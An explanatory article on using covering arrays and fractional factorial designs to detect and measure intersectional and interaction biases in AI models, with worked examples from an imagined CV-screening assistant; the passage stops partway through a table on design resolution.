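# Combinatorial test designs for finding intersectional and interaction biases in AI models

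## Biases that appear only in combinations

Combinatorial test designs select which combinations of inputs to try when there are too many to try them all. Software engineers use them to find faults that appear only when particular settings are combined, and statisticians use related designs to measure how several causes act together. Testing AI models for bias poses a similar problem, because a test that varies one thing at a time can miss a bias that appears only in a combination. For example, a model that screens job applicants may treat women well enough on average, and older applicants too, but still score older women lower, perhaps only for certain jobs or under certain phrasings of its instructions.

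A *factor* is something a tester varies on purpose, such as the applicant's gender, the job or the wording of the prompt. A *level* is one of the values a factor can take. A *cell* combines one level from each of two or more factors, such as "woman, over 55".

### A two-by-two example

Suppose a model scores CVs from 0 to 100. A tester sends it the same CV four times, crossing two genders with two ethnic groups, A and B, and gets these (invented) scores:

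| | Men | Women | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 70 | 62 | 66 |
| Group B | 64 | 44 | 54 |
| Average | 67 | 53 | 60 |

The *main effect* of a factor is the average change in the model's output when that factor changes. Switching from man to woman lowers the output by 8 points in group A and 20 in group B, so the main effect of gender is −14. Switching from group A to group B lowers it by 6 points among men and 18 among women, so the main effect of ethnicity is −12.

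The *additive prediction* for a cell is the output expected if the effects of each factor add up. The overall average is 60, women average 7 points below it, and group B averages 6 points below it. The additive prediction for women in group B is therefore 60 − 7 − 6 = 47. The model gave them 44, and the difference of −3 from the prediction is the *interaction*.

Papers differ in the baseline they use to calculate an interaction, which matters when comparing published figures. *LLM GerryMandering* (Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues, 2026), an audit of how language models describe Indian personas, uses averages, as above. *A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2014), written for epidemiologists, uses a reference cell. With men in group A as the reference, its formula subtracts 8 for gender and 6 for ethnicity from 70 to predict 56, so the interaction is −12. In a balanced two-by-two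 table, the reference-cell figure is always four times the figure based on averages. If one is zero, so is the other, so the choice of baseline affects only the reported size of an interaction.

Main effects can also be zero while the interaction is as large as possible. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018) describes a hypothetical classifier that accepts only Black men and white women. Race and gender are independent and evenly split in the population, so the classifier accepts half of each gender and half of each race, and both main effects are zero. The additive prediction for every cell is a 50% acceptance rate, and every cell's actual rate differs from that by 50 points. An auditor who checked gender and race separately would pass this classifier. The example is artificial, but Kearns and colleagues found similar violations when they applied standard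 machine-learning methods to real datasets.

### Three things called intersectional bias

Researchers use "intersectional bias" for at least three different findings, and a test design that is good at detecting one may be poor at detecting another.

The phrase often means a large gap for a combined group. *Intersectional Divergence* (Germino, Moniz and Chawla, 2025), for instance, measures how far apart a model's errors are for its best-predicted and worst-predicted subgroups. One of the paper's models predicts the risk scores in COMPAS, a dataset on criminal defendants. Its errors barely differed by race overall but did differ by race among women. Since the race gap was not the same for both sexes, this points to an interaction as well. A large gap can also arise without an interaction. If women in group B had scored 56 in the table above, which is 70 minus the two penalties, they would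 still have come last, 14 points behind men in group A, but only because two ordinary biases added up.

Many audits flag a combination when it fares worse than each of its attributes does alone. This rule looks stricter, but it can also flag combinations that have no interaction. Rahul and colleagues give a counterexample with two outcomes. A model rates a woman 3 points higher on anxiety than a reference man, and a Muslim 4 points higher on depression. If the effects add, a Muslim woman is 3 points higher on anxiety and 4 points higher on depression, so her Euclidean distance from the reference is 5 points, which is farther than either identity alone even though the two don't interact.

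Other authors reserve the term for a departure from the additive prediction. In *On the Misalignment Between Legal Notions and Statistical Metrics of Intersectional Fairness*, Kanubala and Valera (2025) classify discrimination by which effects are nonzero. Two main effects without an interaction are "multiple" discrimination, an interaction without main effects is "intersectional" discrimination, and all three effects together are "compounded" discrimination. By these definitions, the CV scores show compounded discrimination, and the classifier that accepts only Black men and white women shows purely intersectional discrimination. In tests on synthetic data of each type, several fairness metrics called "intersectional" responded more strongly to additive or compounded bias than to interaction alone.

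The third finding comes from software testing. *HINTER* (Souani, Soremekun and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that swaps identity words in existing text to look for *hidden biases*, where changing two attributes together changes a model's output but changing either one alone does not. In one case, the tool gave GPT-3.5 a film review that mentioned "people" and "British moviegoers", and the model labelled the review negative. The label stayed negative when the tool replaced only "British" with "Pakistani" and when it replaced only "people" with "trans women", but became positive when it made both replacements.

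Across 18 models, Souani and colleagues found that 16.62% of the errors from double swaps were hidden in this sense, so a tester who changed one attribute at a time would miss about one in six. The figure counts changed outputs, which are not always harmful. For example, a review that becomes "positive" hurts nobody in particular. Some swaps also change more than identity. In another of their examples, the tool changed the description of a cartoon from "so funny and cute" to "so funny and manly", and a shift in predicted sentiment there is hard to interpret as bias against anyone.

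Hidden bias and interaction overlap but are not the same. For example, the classifier that accepts only Black men and white women rejects a white man. Changing either his gender or his race gets him accepted, but changing both gets him rejected again. A tester who compared only the white man with the Black woman would see no difference, even though the interaction is as large as it can be.

### Crenshaw's claim and the statistical definition

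The idea that a combination can exceed its parts came to this field from law. In *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex*, the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw (1989) argued that the intersectional experience of Black women is "greater than the sum of racism and sexism". One of her cases was *DeGraffenreid v General Motors*, in which five Black women challenged the company's seniority system. General Motors had hired no Black women before 1964, and every Black woman it hired after 1970 lost her job in a seniority-based layoff. The court found no sex discrimination because the company had been hiring women all along, though those women were white. It also dismissed the race claim, recommending that the plaintiffs join a separate race suit, and would not let them combine the two grounds. It worried about creating new protected classes "governed only by the mathematical principles of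 permutation and combination".

Rahul and colleagues translate the claim about sums into an interaction, which they rightly call a working definition rather than the theory's own. Later in the same essay, Crenshaw writes that Black women sometimes experience discrimination much as white women do, and sometimes much as Black men do. She adds that they often experience double discrimination, the combined effect of practices that disadvantage by race and practices that disadvantage by sex. Her last case, discrimination against Black women as Black women, is the only one where she says the harm is not the sum of race and sex discrimination. An interaction test detects that case but misses double discrimination, which she counts as part of the same problem.

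Some of Crenshaw's examples involve no excess harm. In *Moore v Hughes Helicopter*, a Black woman alleged race and sex discrimination in promotions, and the court refused to let her represent all the company's women. She had to prove her case from figures on Black women alone, who were too few to yield a statistically significant result. The injury lay in how the court drew its categories. Crenshaw also denied that adding Black women to an existing analysis could fix such exclusions, and swapping identity words in a prompt is close to doing that. So a model with no measurable interactions may still be objectionable under Crenshaw's argument.

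### An interaction depends on the scale

There is a more technical difficulty, too. The same model can show an interaction on one scale of measurement and none on another.

A bias can appear only in combination when a tester looks at a model's decisions, even if the underlying scores contain no interaction. For example, a model might add up a score for each applicant and reject anyone who scores above 1.0, with each of two attributes adding 0.6. An applicant with neither attribute scores 0, an applicant with one scores 0.6, and an applicant with both scores 1.2, so only applicants with both are rejected. A tester who could see the scores would find that each attribute is penalized equally on its own and that the interaction between them is zero.

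Real applicants do not all start from zero. Suppose their starting scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The model then rejects none of the applicants with neither attribute, 60% of those with one, and all of those with both. Each attribute alone raises the rejection rate by 60 percentage points, so adding the two effects predicts a rate of 120%. The actual rate is 100%, so the interaction, measured from the reference cell, is −20 points. A tester looking at averages would report that the two attributes together have a smaller effect than the sum of their separate effects. Yet for the 40% of applicants who start below 0.4, neither attribute alone leads to rejection, but the two together do. A search for failures and an estimate of average effects would therefore give opposite impressions of this model, and both would be correct.

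Whether two factors interact can depend on the scale used to measure their effects, a problem epidemiologists have dealt with for decades. VanderWeele and Knol use data on lung cancer, where the risk was 0.11% for people with neither exposure, 0.67% with asbestos alone, 0.95% with smoking alone and 4.5% with both. The joint risk is about 3 percentage points higher than adding the separate effects predicts, but the joint risk ratio is only 0.78 times the product of the separate risk ratios. They also cite a general result that if both factors affect the outcome, they must interact on some scale. Readers therefore learn little more from a reported "interaction" with no named scale than that both factors matter.

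Whether a model of bias contains an interaction can also depend on the scale of measurement. *Selection in the Presence of Implicit Bias* (2022) assumes that an evaluator discounts a person's value once for each disadvantaged group they belong to, and that the discounts multiply. If the discounts are 0.8 and 0.5, someone in both groups keeps 0.4 of their value, whereas adding the two losses (0.2 and 0.5) would leave 0.3. This difference is an interaction on the raw scale, but it disappears on the log scale because logarithms turn products into sums. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) shows the same effect with 1,000 simulated observations, where the interaction is significant in a regression on the raw outcome but not in one on the logged outcome (p = 0.57).

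Some interactions remain under any change of scale. In *Interpretation of Interaction*, Berrington de González and Cox (2007) call an interaction "removable" if transforming the outcome makes the effects additive. They point out that a reversal, where a factor helps one group and harms another, is never removable, because rescaling can't make the factor affect both groups in the same direction. The classifier that accepts only Black men and white women shows a reversal, since being a woman gets white applicants accepted and Black applicants rejected. Reversals are relatively rare, though, and Berrington de González and Cox warn that counting only reversals as interactions would overlook important cases.

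For a hiring model, the natural scale is usually the share of applicants it rejects, because differences in that share show how many more people are rejected. VanderWeele and Knol make a similar argument for public health. They imagine a drug that raises the cure rate from 2% to 5% in one group and from 4% to 10% in another. The drug multiplies the cure rate by 2.5 in both groups, but 100 doses cure three extra people in the first group and six in the second.

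The answer format can also create interactions. Language models often answer on a four-point or five-point scale, and a yes-or-no decision is coarser still. Rahul and colleagues found that rounding to a four- or five-point scale creates interactions out of purely additive signals. In their synthetic data, rounding alone made about 3 of 738 cells depart from the additive prediction.

### A hiring assistant with eight factors

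Two factors with two levels each make four cells, and a tester can simply run all of them. The trouble starts with realistic numbers of factors. Consider an imaginary hiring assistant, a language model that reads a CV and recommends whether to invite the applicant. A tester wants to vary these:

| Factor | Levels | Example of a level |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 3 | non-binary |
| Ethnicity | 5 | one of five groups |
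| Age | 3 | over 55 |
| Disability | 2 | disclosed |
| Parental status | 2 | has young children |
| Job type | 4 | warehouse work |
| Prompt wording | 4 | "rank strictly on merit" |
| Language | 3 | Spanish |

Five of the factors describe the applicant and three describe the context, and a bias may appear only when an applicant factor combines with a context factor. Multiplying the levels gives 3 × 5 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 4 × 4 × 3 = 8,640 full combinations. A well-funded tester could afford that many short queries to a cheap model, but one CV is weak evidence, and the same query can return different answers on different runs. Using 20 CVs and running each query five times brings the total to 864,000 queries, and a ninth factor with three levels would triple it.

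There are far fewer pairs of levels, 292 in total. Eight factors form 28 pairs of factors, and each pair contributes the number of levels in one factor times the number in the other. Gender and ethnicity give 15 combinations, and disability and parental status give 4. Another way to get 292 is to square the total number of levels (26² = 676), subtract the sum of the squares of each factor's number of levels (92) and halve the result. The same eight factors give 1,850 combinations of three levels.

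In general, *k* factors with *v* levels each have *v*^*k* full combinations, but only C(*k*, *t*) × *v*^*t* combinations of *t* levels, where C(*k*, *t*) is the number of ways to choose *t* factors out of *k*. As factors are added, the first number grows exponentially, while the second, for a fixed *t*, grows only as a power of *k*. Adding that ninth factor raises the full count from 8,640 to 25,920 and the count of pairs from 292 to 370. With eight factors, each test contains 28 pairs, one for each pair of factors, so covering all 292 pairs takes far fewer than 292 tests.

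By contrast, the usual practice is to fix a baseline applicant and change one factor at a time. This takes only 19 tests, the baseline plus one for each of the 18 other levels, but it covers only 154 of the 292 pairs. The 138 pairs it misses are those in which both levels differ from the baseline, and a hidden bias, measured from that baseline, would have to be among them.

With a limited budget, a tester can either check whether any combination of factor values fails or estimate how large each combined effect is. Checking for failures requires each combination to appear in at least one test. Covering arrays, which come from software testing, guarantee this for every combination of values of any t factors, where the tester chooses t. Estimating effects requires enough comparisons between combinations to separate an interaction from the main effects and from noise, and statisticians use factorial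 designs for this.

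## What covering arrays guarantee

A covering array is a table with *N* rows, one for each test, and *k* columns, one for each factor. Each factor can take *v* levels. For any *t* columns, every possible combination of levels must appear in at least one row, and *t* is called the strength of the array. Colbourn (2004), in *Combinatorial Aspects of Covering Arrays*, writes such a table as CA(*N*; *t*, *k*, *v*). He also defines a mixed-level version for factors with different numbers of levels, which testing the hiring assistant requires.

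If some combination of *t* or fewer levels makes a model fail regardless of the other factors, at least one test contains that combination and therefore fails. If every test passes, no such combination exists, and any remaining failure must depend on more than *t* factors.

A bias test also needs a definition of failure, because one rejected applicant is not evidence of bias in the way that a crash is evidence of a software fault. In the examples below, a test fails if the model rejects an applicant but would invite the same applicant with a baseline identity in the same context, so each test takes two queries.

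Testing with an array of strength two is called pairwise testing. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the example of a program that fails only when pressure is below 10 and volume is above 300. If a tester gives each of those factors one level on either side of its threshold, a pairwise suite will always trigger the fault, however many other factors there are. Pairwise testing became the usual choice partly because, for a long time, few tools could generate stronger arrays fast enough to be practical.

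### Four tests for three factors

The smallest useful example has three yes/no factors and strength two. The code for each test lists the factors in order, with 1 for yes and 0 for no:

| Test | Code | Woman | Over 55 | Warehouse job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 000 | no | no | no |
| 2 | 011 | no | yes | yes |
| 3 | 101 | yes | no | yes |
| 4 | 110 | yes | yes | no |

Any two factors take all four combinations 00, 01, 10 and 11, so these four tests cover all 12 pairs of levels. If the model rejects women over 55 for every job, test 4 fails. If it rejects them only for warehouse jobs, all four tests pass, because none of them includes that combination (111).

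Changing one factor at a time from a baseline also takes four tests here (000, 100, 010 and 001). But none of those tests sets two factors to 1 at once, so they would miss both biases.

### How the number of tests grows

Each test contains exactly one combination of levels for any given *t* factors. If each factor has *v* levels, there are *v*^*t* combinations to cover, so an array needs at least *v*^*t* tests. For yes/no factors, that is four tests to cover pairs and eight to cover triples. The number of tests needed grows only slowly as factors are added. *Upper bounds on the size of covering arrays* (Sarkar and Colbourn, 2016) gives a short proof of this that uses random tests.

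Fill in a table of *N* tests by choosing every level at random. A given combination of *t* levels appears in any one test with probability *v*^−*t*, so all *N* tests miss it with probability (1 − *v*^−*t*)^*N*. There are C(*k*, *t*) × *v*^*t* such combinations, so the average number that the table misses is

C(*k*, *t*) × *v*^*t* × (1 − *v*^−*t*)^*N*.

The number of missed combinations is always a whole number, so if its average over all ways of filling in the table is below 1, at least one way misses none and produces a covering array.

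Ten yes/no factors form 45 pairs, and each pair has four combinations of levels, which makes 180 combinations to cover. A set of 18 random tests misses an average of 180 × 0.75^18, or about 1.01, of them. With 19 tests the average is 0.76. Because this is below 1, at least one set of 19 tests misses none and is therefore a covering array. Testing every combination of all ten factors would take 1,024 tests.

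Setting the average equal to 1 and solving for *N* shows how the size grows:

*N* = [ln C(*k*, *t*) + *t* ln *v*] / ln[*v*^*t* / (*v*^*t* − 1)].

Only the first term depends on the number of factors. Since C(*k*, *t*) is smaller than *k*^*t*, that term grows no faster than *t* ln *k*. For pairs of yes/no factors, doubling the number of factors adds about five tests to this bound. In any construction, the number of tests must grow at least logarithmically with the number of factors. Two factors with identical columns would never take different levels, so all *k* columns must differ, and *N* rows allow only *v*^*N* different columns.

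Raising the strength adds many more tests than adding factors does. The denominator is close to 1/*v*^*t*, so raising the strength by one multiplies the number of tests by at least roughly *v*. For ten yes/no factors, the random argument gives 19 tests for pairs and 52 for triples.

Random tests are far from the best possible, however. Colbourn prints an array that covers all triples of ten yes/no factors in 13 tests, and pairs need only six:

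```
1111111111
1111000000
1000111000
0100100110
0010010101
0001001011
```

The first test sets every factor to 1, which covers the combination 11 for every pair of factors. In the other five tests, each factor equals 1 exactly twice, and no two factors equal 1 in the same pair of tests. So for any two factors, there is a test where only the first equals 1 and another where only the second does, which covers 10 and 01. At most four of the five tests have a 1 for either factor, so both equal 0 in at least one test, which covers 00.

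There are exactly ten ways to choose two tests out of five, so this construction stops at ten factors. Katona, and independently Kleitman and Spencer, proved in 1973 that no other construction does better. In the form that Serra, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints*, use, *N* tests can cover all pairs of at most C(*N* − 1, ⌈*N*/2⌉) yes/no factors, where ⌈*N*/2⌉ is half of *N*, rounded up:

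| Tests | Most yes/no factors | All combinations of those factors |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 8 |
| 5 | 4 | 16 |
| 6 | 10 | 1,024 |
| 7 | 15 | 32,768 |
| 8 | 35 | about 34 billion |

Sarkar and Colbourn knew of no exact formula for any other strength or number of levels.

The hiring assistant's factors have more levels, so the minimum number of tests is higher. Its largest factors are ethnicity (five levels), job type (four) and prompt wording (four). Ethnicity and job type have 5 × 4 = 20 combinations, and each test contains only one of them, so covering all pairs takes at least 20 tests. Covering all triples takes at least 5 × 4 × 4 = 80. In general, covering all *t*-way combinations takes at least as many tests as the product of the *t* largest numbers of levels.

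Twenty-five tests are enough to cover all 292 pairs. A tester can start from an orthogonal array, a stricter kind of table in which every combination appears equally often. One such array covers all pairs of levels across six five-level factors in 25 tests. For factors with only three or four levels, the tester merges the surplus levels. The tester then adds disability and parental status to the same tests so that both values of each appear with every level of the other factors. Changing one factor at a time covers 154 pairs in 19 tests. It takes 81 random tests for the average number of missed pairs to fall below 1.

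### Building an array

Testers rarely have a ready-made table that fits their factors, so they use software to build one. Most of these generators are greedy, meaning they make the best available choice at each step without looking ahead.

One approach adds tests one at a time. A random test covers, on average, a quarter of the uncovered pairs of yes/no levels, so the best available test must cover at least that many. With ten yes/no factors, the first test covers 45 of the 180 pairs and leaves 135. The second can leave at most 101, and the third at most 75. Sarkar and Colbourn's analysis of this process guarantees full coverage with 15 tests, compared with 19 for purely random ones.

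Finding the best next test can be slow. *The AETG System* (Cohen, Dalal and colleagues, 1997) describes a generator, AETG, that instead creates several candidate tests and keeps the one that covers the most new combinations.

Another approach adds a factor at a time. Lei (2005), in *In-Parameter-Order*, describes this strategy for pairs, and Lei, Kacker and colleagues, in *IPOG*, extend it to any strength. It has three steps:

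1. List every combination of the first *t* factors.
2. Add a column for the next factor, choosing its level in each existing test so as to cover as many new combinations as possible.
3. Add tests for any combinations that are still uncovered, then return to step 2 for the next factor.

For three yes/no factors and strength two, the first step gives 00, 01, 10 and 11. Adding the levels 0, 1, 1 and 0 in the third column produces 000, 011, 101 and 110, the four tests from the earlier example. These tests cover every pair, so the third step adds no more.

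A fourth factor creates 12 new pairs, four with each existing factor. The greedy choice might go as follows:

| Existing test | Level of fourth factor | New pairs covered |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 3 |
| 011 | 1 | 3 |
| 101 | 1 (tied with 0) | 2 |
| 110 | 0 | 2 |

This covers 10 of the 12 pairs. One missing pair sets the third factor to 0 and the fourth to 1, and the other sets the third to 1 and the fourth to 0. No single test can contain both, so the generator adds two tests and ends with six.

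Five tests would have been enough. If the fourth factor takes the levels 0, 1, 1 and 1 instead, the first four tests cover only nine new pairs, but a fifth test, 1110, covers all three that are missing. A greedy generator can miss this smaller array because the choice that leads to it covers fewer new pairs at first. A tester who pays for each query may therefore want to run more than one generator and use the smallest array.

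Memory also becomes a problem at high strengths. With 54 three-level factors and strength six, there are 18,828,003,285 combinations to track. Sarkar and Colbourn avoid storing them by generating random tests until few combinations remain uncovered, then adding one test for each of those. In this case, 12,402 random tests and 760 extra ones were enough, for a total of 13,162, compared with 17,197 in the best array known at the time.

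### Impossible combinations

Some combinations cannot occur. For example, the company may have no Spanish version of one prompt wording. Deleting every test that combines Spanish with that wording would break the guarantee, because each test for the hiring assistant contains 28 pairs, and deleting it also removes the other 27. The generator has to apply the constraint while it builds the array, by removing the impossible pair from the list of pairs to cover and rejecting any choice of level that would create it.

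Constraints can also combine to rule out pairs that nobody has listed as forbidden. If the tester has warehouse adverts only in English, and one prompt wording exists only in Spanish, warehouse jobs can never appear with that wording. The generator must detect such pairs in advance, or it will keep searching for a test that does not exist.

*An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Qin, Cui and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example with three operating systems, three browsers, two types of network and two databases, which make 36 combinations. Two of these are ruled out because Internet Explorer on Linux cannot run on the local network. Nine tests cover every valid pair in the remaining 34. No smaller suite could, because there are nine pairs of operating system and browser and each test covers only one of them.

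Finding the smallest array becomes much harder once a tester forbids pairs. Serra and colleagues study yes/no factors, for which the simple formula above solves the problem when no pairs are forbidden. With forbidden pairs, the problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. Forbidding a pair can raise or lower the minimum number of tests, because it restricts how the generator can fill in the table but also leaves one fewer pair to cover. In one example with five yes/no factors, the minimum is six tests with no forbidden pairs, six with one, five with two, and six again with three.

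Serra and colleagues also compared generators on 300 random problems with 10 to 50 yes/no factors and 1 to 80 forbidden pairs. Their own method sometimes ran out of time, but whenever it finished, its array was at least as short as those from AETG and from ACTS, NIST's free generator. For 76 of the problems, they proved that no array could cover every allowed pair without including a forbidden one. ACTS still returned an array for all 76. Each of those arrays must omit an allowed pair or include a forbidden one, so a generator's output is worth checking against the list of pairs.

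A bias test should also limit its exclusions to impossible combinations. A 60-year-old applicant with young children is unusual, but if a tester excludes that combination to keep the CVs realistic, the guarantee no longer applies to a bias against such applicants.

### Combinations larger than the strength

A pairwise suite does not guarantee coverage of every triple. For the hiring assistant, 25 tests can contain at most 25 of the 80 combinations of ethnicity, job type and prompt wording, so they miss at least 55. If the model mistreats one ethnic group only for warehouse jobs with the wording "rank strictly on merit", a tester who doesn't know which triple to look for has at most a 31% chance of including it in the suite.

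Coverage of triples is somewhat better across all the factors. Each test contains 56 triples, so 25 tests could cover up to 1,400 of the 1,850, though some will overlap. Coverage is lowest among the three factors with the most levels. In this example, two of them are the job and the prompt wording, which are part of the context and easy to neglect in a test of identity bias.

A bias that disappears in some contexts also depends on a larger combination of factors. Suppose the model rejects women over 55 except when the prompt tells it to rank strictly on merit. A pairwise array may include only one test with a woman over 55, and if that test uses the merit wording, the model passes. The array has covered the pair but missed the bias, which also depends on the wording.

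### Finding the responsible combination

*Constrained Detecting Arrays* (2021) notes that a failed test in a covering array shows that something is wrong, but generally not which combination caused it. In the four-test example, suppose only test 4 fails, the one with a woman over 55 applying for a job outside the warehouse. The three passing tests rule out every pair they contain. Three pairs remain: woman and over 55, woman and non-warehouse job, and over 55 and non-warehouse job. Each appears only in test 4, so the results cannot show which of them caused the failure.

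If exactly one pair is responsible, two more tests will identify it. Test 111 contains only the first of the three remaining pairs, and test 100 contains only the second. If both pass, the third pair is responsible. This approach works well when the tester can run more tests after seeing the results.

Colbourn and McClary proposed two kinds of array that identify the responsible combination without a second round of tests. In a *locating array*, no two combinations appear in exactly the same set of tests, so if one combination is responsible, the pattern of passes and failures is unique to it. *Faster Location in Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Dougherty, Green and Kim, 2023) includes a locating array for pairs of values among four yes/no factors. It has seven tests, two more than coverage alone requires.

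A *detecting array* meets the stronger condition that every combination not responsible for a failure appears in at least one passing test. The tester can then find the responsible combination by listing the combinations that appear only in failed tests. *Disjoint spread systems and fault location* (2021) notes that this may be faster than matching patterns.

This extra information requires more tests, because every pair in a detecting array must appear at least twice. If a pair appeared in only one test, and that test failed because of another pair, a tester could not rule out the first pair as a cause. Testing the hiring assistant would therefore take at least 40 tests, twice the minimum for coverage.

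Constructing the arrays also takes a lot of computation, especially when more than one combination may be responsible. Twenty three-level factors have 1,710 pairs of levels. To locate two responsible pairs at once, an array must give a different pattern for each of 1,461,195 sets of two, and checking every set against every other takes more than a trillion comparisons. Dougherty and colleagues reduce the work by grouping sets according to how many tests they appear in, since two sets with different counts cannot have the same pattern. Most earlier work allowed for only one responsible combination, and as far as they knew, theirs were the first nontrivial arrays that could locate two.

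That limit is a serious problem for bias testing because a model may well have several biases at once, and even an ordinary bias against a single group makes many pairs responsible. If the hiring assistant rejected every woman, all 23 pairs that combine "woman" with a level of another factor would be responsible. An array designed to locate one or two pairs could not then reliably identify any of them. Locating and detecting arrays therefore suit a model that passes nearly every test better than one with widespread biases.

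### When the same test can pass or fail

The guarantee of a covering array also assumes, as *Using simulated annealing for locating array construction* (2019) states, that a test fails if it contains a failure-triggering combination and passes otherwise. Under this assumption, one test containing such a combination is enough to expose the failure. Language models often violate this assumption because the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs.

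If an affected pair leads to a biased rejection 30% of the time, independently on each run, a suite that contains the pair once has a 30% chance of revealing the bias. With five appearances the chance rises to 83%, and it takes nine to pass 95%. The array guarantees that the suite includes every pair, but not that an affected pair will produce a biased rejection during testing.

A pairwise test suite checks some pairs of levels more thoroughly than others, and it is weakest on pairs that appear in only one test. Even in the smallest possible arrays, many pairs appear more than once. Dougherty and colleagues counted the appearances in a seven-test array for 15 yes/no factors, which has 420 pairs of levels. The array covers 39% of them once, 46% twice and 14% three times. A tester who sees only that every test passed would not know which pairs the suite checked more thoroughly.

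One remedy is to require every combination to appear at least λ (lambda) times, where the tester chooses λ. This multiplies the minimum number of tests by λ, so the hiring assistant would need at least 100 tests for every pair to appear five times. *Upper Bounds for Covering Arrays of Higher Index* (2022) notes that arrays of exactly this minimum size exist when all factors have the same number of levels, there are few factors, and λ is large enough. With more factors, the size can be well above the minimum. For example, Dougherty and colleagues used 168 tests to cover every triple of 40 three-level factors at least twice, although the simple minimum is 54.

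Running the 25-test suite five times would also include each pair at least five times, for a total of 125 tests, but the repeats would combine each pair with the same values of the other factors. New tests vary those values and so cover more triples, while repeats are better for measuring how much the answer to a particular prompt varies. The best split between new tests and repeats depends on how random the model's answers are.

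Random outputs also make it harder to find the responsible combination. With a detecting array, a single chance pass is enough to wrongly rule out that combination. Dougherty and colleagues therefore build locating arrays in which the patterns of test results for different combinations differ in at least λ tests. If λ is three, a single wrong result still leaves the true pattern closer to the observed one than any other.

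## What factorial designs measure and what they confuse

A covering array ensures that a combination appears in at least one test, but one noisy answer reveals little about how large a bias is. Factorial designs measure its size by comparing averages over many answers.

A full factorial design runs every combination of factor levels, so *k* factors with two levels each need 2^*k* runs. The table below adds a third factor, prompt wording, to the earlier invented CV scores. A plus sign means group B, a woman, or the wording "rank strictly on merit". A minus sign means group A, a man, or neutral wording.

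| Ethnicity (E) | Gender (G) | Wording (W) | E×G | E×W | G×W | E×G×W | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| − | − | − | + | + | + | − | 70 |
| − | − | + | + | − | − | + | 70 |
| − | + | − | − | + | − | + | 62 |
| − | + | + | − | − | + | − | 62 |
| + | − | − | − | − | + | + | 64 |
| + | − | + | − | + | − | − | 64 |
| + | + | − | + | − | − | − | 44 |
| + | + | + | + | + | + | + | 56 |
| **−9** | **−11** | **+3** | **−3** | **+3** | **+3** | **+3** | *contrasts* |

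The imaginary model behind these scores subtracts 8 points for women and 6 for group B. It subtracts another 12 for women in group B, but only under the neutral wording.

In a product column, each row's sign is the product of the factors' signs in that row. Testers measure an effect by its *contrast*, which is the average score in the plus rows of its column minus the average in the minus rows. The four women average 56 and the four men 67, so the gender contrast is −11. In the E×G column, the plus rows average 60 and the minus rows 63, so the contrast is −3.

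The same calculation fits a regression model in which E, G and W are each −1 or +1:

score = b₀ + b₁E + b₂G + b₃W + b₄EG + b₅EW + b₆GW + b₇EGW + noise

Each coefficient is half its contrast, because going from −1 to +1 is a step of two. The model has eight coefficients for eight cells, so it can reproduce any set of eight cell averages exactly.

Contrasts use another convention for the size of an interaction. Under the neutral wording alone, the E×G contrast is −6, which is twice the −3 by which women in group B depart from their additive prediction and half the −12 from the reference-cell formula. Under the merit wording, the contrast is zero. The −3 in the table is the average of the contrasts for the two wordings.

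Every score enters every contrast, which makes the design efficient. For each of the three factors, eight runs compare four scores with four others. A tester who changed one factor at a time would compare the baseline with one other test for each factor. Matching the factorial design's precision would take four runs of each of these four tests, 16 in all, and the results would still contain no information about interactions. *BiAxisBias* (2026), an audit of language models, acknowledges that its main experiment, which changes one factor at a time across 18 conditions, has this limit. It examines interactions in a separate full grid of 24 combinations, with 33,600 responses from seven models.

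Averaging dilutes a bias confined to one cell. The 12-point penalty in one of the eight cells shifts each of the seven contrasts by only 3 points. With eight two-level factors, it would shift each contrast by less than 0.1 points. A tester should therefore look at the individual cells as well as the contrasts.

### Fractions and aliasing

Full factorial designs quickly become large as factors are added, and most of what they measure is of little interest. ReliaWiki's *Two Level Fractional Factorial Designs* gives the example of eight two-level factors, which require 256 runs, with 219 degrees of freedom going to interactions of three or more factors. Fractional designs rely on the assumption that such interactions are mostly unimportant. They use only a balanced subset of the full design's runs, which makes some effects impossible to separate.

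The four tests 000, 011, 101 and 110, which cover all pairs of three yes/no factors, are also half of a full factorial. If the factors are ethnicity, gender and wording, these tests return the scores 70, 62, 64 and 44 from the table. At least two simple explanations fit those scores perfectly. Women in group B may face an extra penalty while the wording makes no difference. Or there may be no interaction at all, and the merit wording adds 6 points to everyone's score. The two explanations differ only in the cells that the tester has not run:

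| Untested combination | Score if women in group B face an extra penalty | Score if the merit wording adds 6 points | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, man, merit | 70 | 76 | 70 |
| Group A, woman, neutral | 62 | 56 | 62 |
| Group B, man, neutral | 64 | 58 | 64 |
| Group B, woman, merit | 44 | 50 | 56 |

Neither explanation is right, as the last row shows, but nothing in the four tests can reveal that.

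This happens because, in these four tests, the wording column is the E×G column with every sign reversed. The measured E×G contrast is the true E×G contrast minus the true wording contrast, or −3 − 3 = −6. Statisticians call this aliasing. It can also hide a bias completely, because if both true contrasts were −6, the measured one would be zero. The main effects have the same problem. The gender contrast is mixed with the interaction between ethnicity and wording, so it comes out at −14 instead of −11.

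Repeating the four tests would give a more precise estimate of the same mixture. Chen (2026), in *The precision of fractional factorial designs under randomization*, finds that a fraction and the full design have the same estimated precision on average when both use the same number of experimental units (CVs, in a hiring audit). The fraction puts more units in each cell, but it also gives each cell more weight.

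This weakens the case for fractions in tests of language models. A new prompt costs about as much as a repeat of an old one, so a tester who can run 800 queries gains nothing by using four cells instead of eight. Fractions make more sense when there are too many cells to run each one once, or when every new cell is expensive. A tester can also plan to run the missing half later. Chen shows that the two halves then work as one full design if outcomes do not depend on the stage. An update to the model between stages could break that condition.

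### Resolution III, IV and V

Statisticians grade fractional factorial designs by their *resolution*, written as a Roman numeral. In a design of resolution *R*, no effect of *p* factors is aliased with an effect of fewer than *R* − *p* factors.

| Resolution | What main effects are mixed with | What two-way interactions are mixed with | Smallest example |
|---|---|---|---|
| III | Two-way interactions | Main effects | 3 factors in 4 runs |
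| IV | Three-way or larger interactions | Each other | 4 factors in 8 runs |
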